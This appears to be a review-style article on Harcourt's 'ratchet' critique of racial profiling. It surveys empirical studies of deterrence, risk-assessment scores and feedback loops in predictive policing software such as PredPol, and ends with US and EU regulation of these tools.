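Heaton (2010), in *Understanding the Effects of Anti-Profiling Policies*, studied what happened as New Jersey moved towards race-neutral policing after a racial profiling scandal. He estimated that the scandal and the reforms that followed reduced annual arrests of minorities for motor vehicle theft by between 16% and 33%. As police paid less attention to minorities, vehicle theft increased in the areas where minorities lived. His elasticity estimates gave no sign that minorities respond differently from the general population. He found little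 strong evidence that other offending increased. He found similar patterns in Maryland, where a profiling scandal had broken several years earlier.

This is the most direct evidence on Harcourt's condition, and it does not favour the assumption that the targeted group responds less. If elasticities are equal and one group offends more, the first extra searches of that group deter more people than the same searches of another group would. Heaton found no difference in responsiveness, but that does not prove that there is none. His theft data are also by area, and people from outside an area commit some of its thefts. Victims usually report vehicle theft, whereas the ratchet argument applies best to drug carrying, which usually goes unreported.

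Drivers also seem to respond to the risk of a stop. Kalinowski, Ross and Ross (2021), in *Endogenous Driving Behavior in Tests of Racial Profiling*, compared driving in daylight, when police can more easily see a motorist's race, with driving in darkness. Among motorists stopped in Massachusetts and Tennessee, only African Americans drove more slowly in daylight, and the difference was concentrated among the faster drivers. African Americans were also the only group less likely to have a fatal accident in daylight. These findings are hard to reconcile with zero elasticity, at least for speeding. They do not show whether white motorists speed more when police are watching someone else, which is the kind of response Harcourt's claim about rising crime depends on.

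Belgian police announced some of their speed checks in advance, on a rota that did not appear to depend on where people sped, which made deterrence easier to measure. Eeckhout and colleagues used records from the province of Eastern Flanders for 2000 to 2003, covering 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets, to compare drivers on announced stretches of road with drivers elsewhere. They estimated that a little more enforcement would save lives worth about as much as it cost. The study measures the response of motorists in general, so it does not show whether one group responds more than another, but a police force could use the same design to find out.

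Evidence from street stops suggests a weaker response. When the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020, and again during the protests after the killing of George Floyd, police made far fewer stops and frisks. Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke found in *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* that hit rates generally rose as stops fell, and that stops did not reduce crime in the short run. They ruled out changes in crime as the reason for the higher hit rates, which suggests that officers were dropping the stops least likely to produce a hit. People may need longer than a few months to notice that police are making fewer stops. If they never notice, the fixed-rate arithmetic, with its growing disparity, describes street stops better than the table above.

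Equal hit rates do not prove that deterrence has brought two groups' offending together, either. State troopers in Texas search black and Hispanic motorists more than twice as often as white motorists and are no more likely to find contraband, which is consistent with the equilibrium the economists predict. But Feigenberg and Miller, in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, compared search behaviour across and within troopers and found that search rates were unrelated to the share of searches that succeeded. They calculated that troopers could search every racial group at the same rate, make as many searches as before, and find more contraband. The case against unequal searching on those highways does not need an estimate of elasticity, because the unequal searches were not producing more finds.

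## Feedback loops in predictive policing software and risk scores

The tools that American courts and parole boards use to score a person's risk of reoffending generally leave race out, but Harcourt thinks this makes little difference. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race* (2010), he responded to reformers who hoped to shrink prisons by releasing the prisoners with the lowest scores. He argued that risk "has collapsed into prior criminal history", which has itself become a proxy for race, so releasing people by score would worsen the racial imbalance in prisons. He would rather send fewer people to prison. In the 2015 version of the essay, he says the ratchet effect is likely for everyone in a higher-risk category, whether or not race defines that category.

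Suppose a prison holds 500 black and 500 white prisoners, and a quarter of the black prisoners and two-fifths of the white ones have low risk scores. Releasing everyone with a low score frees 125 black prisoners and 200 white ones. The black share of the prison rises from 50% to 56%, although it now holds 125 fewer black people. Harcourt objects to the higher black share, but someone who cares more about the number of black prisoners could welcome the policy. This one-time change becomes a ratchet only if the scores affect later records, for example because officers supervise high-scoring people more closely and so catch them breaking more rules.

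Harcourt also uses historical evidence, as Marquette University Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* recounts. Parole boards openly used race as a predictor between the 1930s and the 1970s. When mental hospitals began to admit people according to predicted risk, the non-white share of admissions rose from 18.3% in 1968 to 31.7% in 1978. That rise is consistent with his argument, but the hospitals were also emptying in those years, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the rise came from the new admission criteria.

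A risk score based on arrest records can preserve a disparity that profiling created without increasing it, even if the score ignores race. In the book's example, the minority makes up 25% of offenders but 47% of arrests after a year of profiling. If police then divided their searches evenly among people with a recent arrest, 47% of searches would be of minority members, the same share as under Harcourt's updating rule. That share would keep growing only if searches of minority members with a record still succeeded more often than searches of majority members with the same record.

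Many scores count arrests that never led to a conviction. The advocacy page *criminal justice bias* reports that 95% of the jurisdictions in its database include prior arrests, or current or pending charges, when they calculate risk. Researchers usually test these scores against later arrests, as Skeem and Lowenkamp did for 34,794 people convicted of federal offences. But a comment on their work from Marquette University Law School points out that a long record also makes someone a "usual suspect". If police watch people with long records more closely, a score can predict arrests well and still exaggerate differences in offending.

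### Sending patrols back to the same places

Software that forecasts where crime will happen can create a feedback loop. Patrols go where police have recorded crime, find more offences there, and add them to the records behind the next forecast. Harcourt's 2003 article uses the similar phrase "feedback effect" for the deterrent response, which instead slows the ratchet.

Most of the research concerns PredPol, an American company that divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and tells officers which ones to patrol on each shift. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the predicted crime rate in area *r* at time *t*:

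λ*ᵣ*(*t*) = μ*ᵣ* + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ*ᵣ* is the area's long-run rate, and the sum covers every past incident recorded there, with *tᵢ* the time of each. A new record immediately raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed that depends on ω. The formula uses no information about race or individuals. It also doesn't adjust for how many officers were present to record incidents, so the forecast can rise because of added patrols even when crime hasn't increased.

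Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran this algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use independently of police data by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. By this measure, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. If police had followed the algorithm through 2011, they would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

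That result involves no loop, because the patrols did not change the records. Lum and Isaac then added a loop by increasing recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and feeding the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted areas and those for other areas widened. The 20% figure is an assumption. Because the increase is always a fifth of the crimes already recorded, it cannot push an area's share of recorded crime towards 100% as Harcourt's rule can.

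Lum and Isaac do not discuss Harcourt, and their loop differs from his. Under Harcourt's updating rule, the disparity stops growing if the groups offend equally. In Oakland, it grew even though drug use was roughly equal, because the software flags only the highest-ranked squares, so a square with slightly more recorded crime gets all the extra attention.

### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues prove that predictive policing can create a runaway feedback loop. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for the recorded incidents in each area.

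1. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A, or λ_B in area B.
3. After a find, the officer adds a ball of the same colour to the urn.

If the urn holds *n*_A and *n*_B balls, the odds that the next ball added will be for A are

(*n*_A / *n*_B) × (λ_A / λ_B)

This formula is the same as Harcourt's, except that areas replace groups and the mix of balls replaces the division of searches. Ensign and colleagues do not cite him and seem to have reached it independently. As in his fixed-rate model, offending does not respond to policing, and the area with more crime eventually gets almost all the patrols, however small the difference. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the share of patrols going to the 11% area tends to 100%. If the rates are equal, the share settles at a random level that depends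 on the starting records and the early draws.

Harcourt's model shifts searches much faster than the urn does, because its police consider only last year's arrests, while the urn keeps every record. At rates of 10% and 11%, Harcourt's rule would turn an even split of searches into 90–10 in about 23 years. In the urn, each new ball matters less as the total grows. Ignoring luck, the 11% area would reach a 90% share only after the other area's balls had grown about 3.5-billion-fold. The proof is correct about the limit, but over any period that matters to a police department, the starting records and early luck would affect the split more than a one-point difference in crime.

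The feedback loop develops faster when the software discards older data. To imitate software that trains on recent data, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in their simulations a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They started with the 609 and 379 incidents on record in the two Oakland areas with the most drug records, and estimated that 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day took place there. If patrols were divided in proportion to crime, the first area would get 56.7% of them, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

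Their correction adjusts for how often police visit each place. When a patrol finds crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one to the urn only if the second draw differs in colour from the first. If 90% of patrols go to A, this discards 90% of the finds from A and only 10% of those from B, which cancels the effect of the extra patrols. The ratio of balls in the urn then settles at the true ratio of crime rates. An analyst can filter PredPol's data in the same way without altering the software. In simulations with this filter, PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around the correct level. The filter serves the same purpose as dividing finds by searches in Harcourt's example. It works only if patrols are equally good at detecting crime in both areas.

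Harcourt would still object to the corrected system, because it divides patrols in proportion to crime, as defenders of profiling recommend. In Oakland, the first area would receive 56.7% of patrols but account for about 63% of all finds.

### When victims supply the data

PredPol has said that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences. Most crime records start with the public. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), around 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police at the scene.

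The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the same two Oakland areas to show how much this matters, assuming that residents' reports reflect the true crime rates. These results are not in their paper.

| Weight on crimes police discover | Weight on crimes residents report | Long-run share of patrols in the first area |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
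| 10% | 90% | 57% |
| 0% | 100% | 56.7% (the correct share) |

Even a few accurate reports prevent runaway feedback, and the loop almost disappears when most of the data comes from reports. Drug possession belongs near the top of the table and burglary near the bottom, which agrees with Harcourt's view that the ratchet is strongest for offences that mostly go unreported. In Ensign and colleagues' simulation of PredPol itself, however, forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported incidents.

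The table also depends on the reports being accurate, which Lum disputes in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Lum was replying to critics who thought the Oakland study had used only arrests. The data also included drug incidents that led to no arrest, and Lum argues that citizens' reports would be biased too, because some communities report more crime than others.

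Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, estimate how large this bias could be. They simulated crime in Bogotá from a survey in which 13% to 33% of victims, depending on the district, had reported the crime to police. They then trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes alone and had it pick 50 hot spots a day. Usaquén had the highest share of victims, at 18% of residents, and the lowest reporting rate. It received 20% of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, received 126%. Adjusting for each district's reporting rate made the number of hot spots per district more accurate, but the model still often chose the wrong locations.

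Patrols in this simulation neither deter crime nor add to the records, so the error never grows. The error also need not harm minorities in the way Harcourt describes. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults by black offenders on black victims, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Areas where people report less would get too few patrols rather than too many. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for such areas by comparing each one's records with those of similar places. An unusual pattern would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that crimes were missing from the records.

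### Evidence from police departments

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small areas to patrol. Software drew the map from reported crimes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst drew it on the others. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

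The ethnic mix of arrests hardly differed between days when analysts chose the target areas and days when the software did. In the Foothill division, for instance, police arrested 117 black, 700 Latino and 199 white people on the analysts' days, and 118, 756 and 218 on the software's days. Across the three divisions, arrests inside the target areas rose from 169 on the analysts' days to 326 on the software's days, adjusted for the number of days, but the software had also picked areas with more than twice as much recorded crime.

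Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, disclose in the published version that they co-founded PredPol. Their trial is good evidence that the software did not change who was arrested compared with human analysts. But it could not have detected a ratchet, because each division switched between the two kinds of map from day to day while keeping a single set of crime records. Any gradual distortion of those records would have affected both kinds of map.

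Human analysts can also start a loop if they send patrols wherever last month's map shows the most crime. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared software with this older method, hot spots policing, in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. Both methods became biased. The software was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. Sometimes the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues credit Lum and Isaac with revealing the unfairness of predictive policing in 2016, thirteen years after Harcourt's first article on the ratchet. Their simulation shares Harcourt's fixed-rate assumption, because patrols in it do not deter crime.

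*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found that patrols deterred crime in one American city. In November 2019, the city's police added burglary to the crimes behind their PredPol forecasts. Some squares then dropped off the officers' maps, but the software kept calculating forecasts for them, so Jabri could compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with squares that had similar forecasts but no such instruction. The patrols prevented about three serious crimes for every thousand squares, with no sign that the crime had moved nearby. Reported traffic incidents appeared to rise.

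This suggests that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software counts. After patrols deter robbery in a square, a forecast based on robberies will send fewer officers there, while one based on traffic offences would send more. The city's forecasts did not use traffic offences, yet the racial disparity in arrests widened. For serious violent crime, it widened because arrests of white people fell. There were also signs that traffic arrests of black people rose. Jabri thinks officers may enforce the law more unequally in squares the software has flagged. The widening disparity that worries Harcourt can therefore occur without his updating rule.

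### Forecasts without the statistical mistake

Barnes and Margalioth objected that the police in Harcourt's argument misread their own data. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024) consider police who interpret every arrest correctly but may still patrol the wrong places. Their paper, *Predictive Enforcement*, reviews the work of Ensign and colleagues and of Knowles, Persico and Todd, but not Harcourt's.

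In one version of their model, a police chief divides patrols between area B, where crime is known to be high, and area A, which switches unpredictably between safe and crime-prone periods. The chief finds out about A only by patrolling it. A chief who thinks only about today's results will patrol A if

*p* > *c* / (λ*x*)

where *p* is the chance that A is in a crime-prone period, λ*x* is its crime rate in such a period, and *c* is the value of using the same patrol in B.

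Suppose A is crime-prone 35% of the time and is worth patrolling only if the chance that it is currently crime-prone is above 40%. Once patrols leave A, the chief's estimate of that chance settles at 35%, so the patrols never return, even when crime there is high. B then gets too much policing because nobody is observing A. A chief who also valued information would, in some such cases, keep a few patrols in A to check.

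Che and colleagues prove that in the long run the short-sighted chief does no better with crime data than without it, unless residents also report crimes. This remains true when offenders respond to the policing they expect, but the chief who values information deters more crime. The model supports Barnes's proposal for random searches, since these would reveal what was happening in A. It also shows that correcting the statistics would not by itself prevent over-policing. But it does not reproduce the ratchet, because the chief never mistakes extra arrests for extra crime.

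### Regulation

In June 2024, the National Academies held a workshop on predictive policing in response to two executive orders from President Biden, one on police accountability and one on artificial intelligence. President Trump revoked both orders in January 2025.

The European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency simulated feedback loops in predictive policing for a 2022 report on bias in algorithms, and recommended testing systems for bias before and during use. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. It covers only predictions about people, so it does not apply to purely place-based forecasts like PredPol's.

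The Act deals with feedback loops separately, in its rules for systems it classes as high-risk. If such a system keeps learning after its release, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs will become inputs for later predictions. This duty addresses the same step as Harcourt's criticism of the updating rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.
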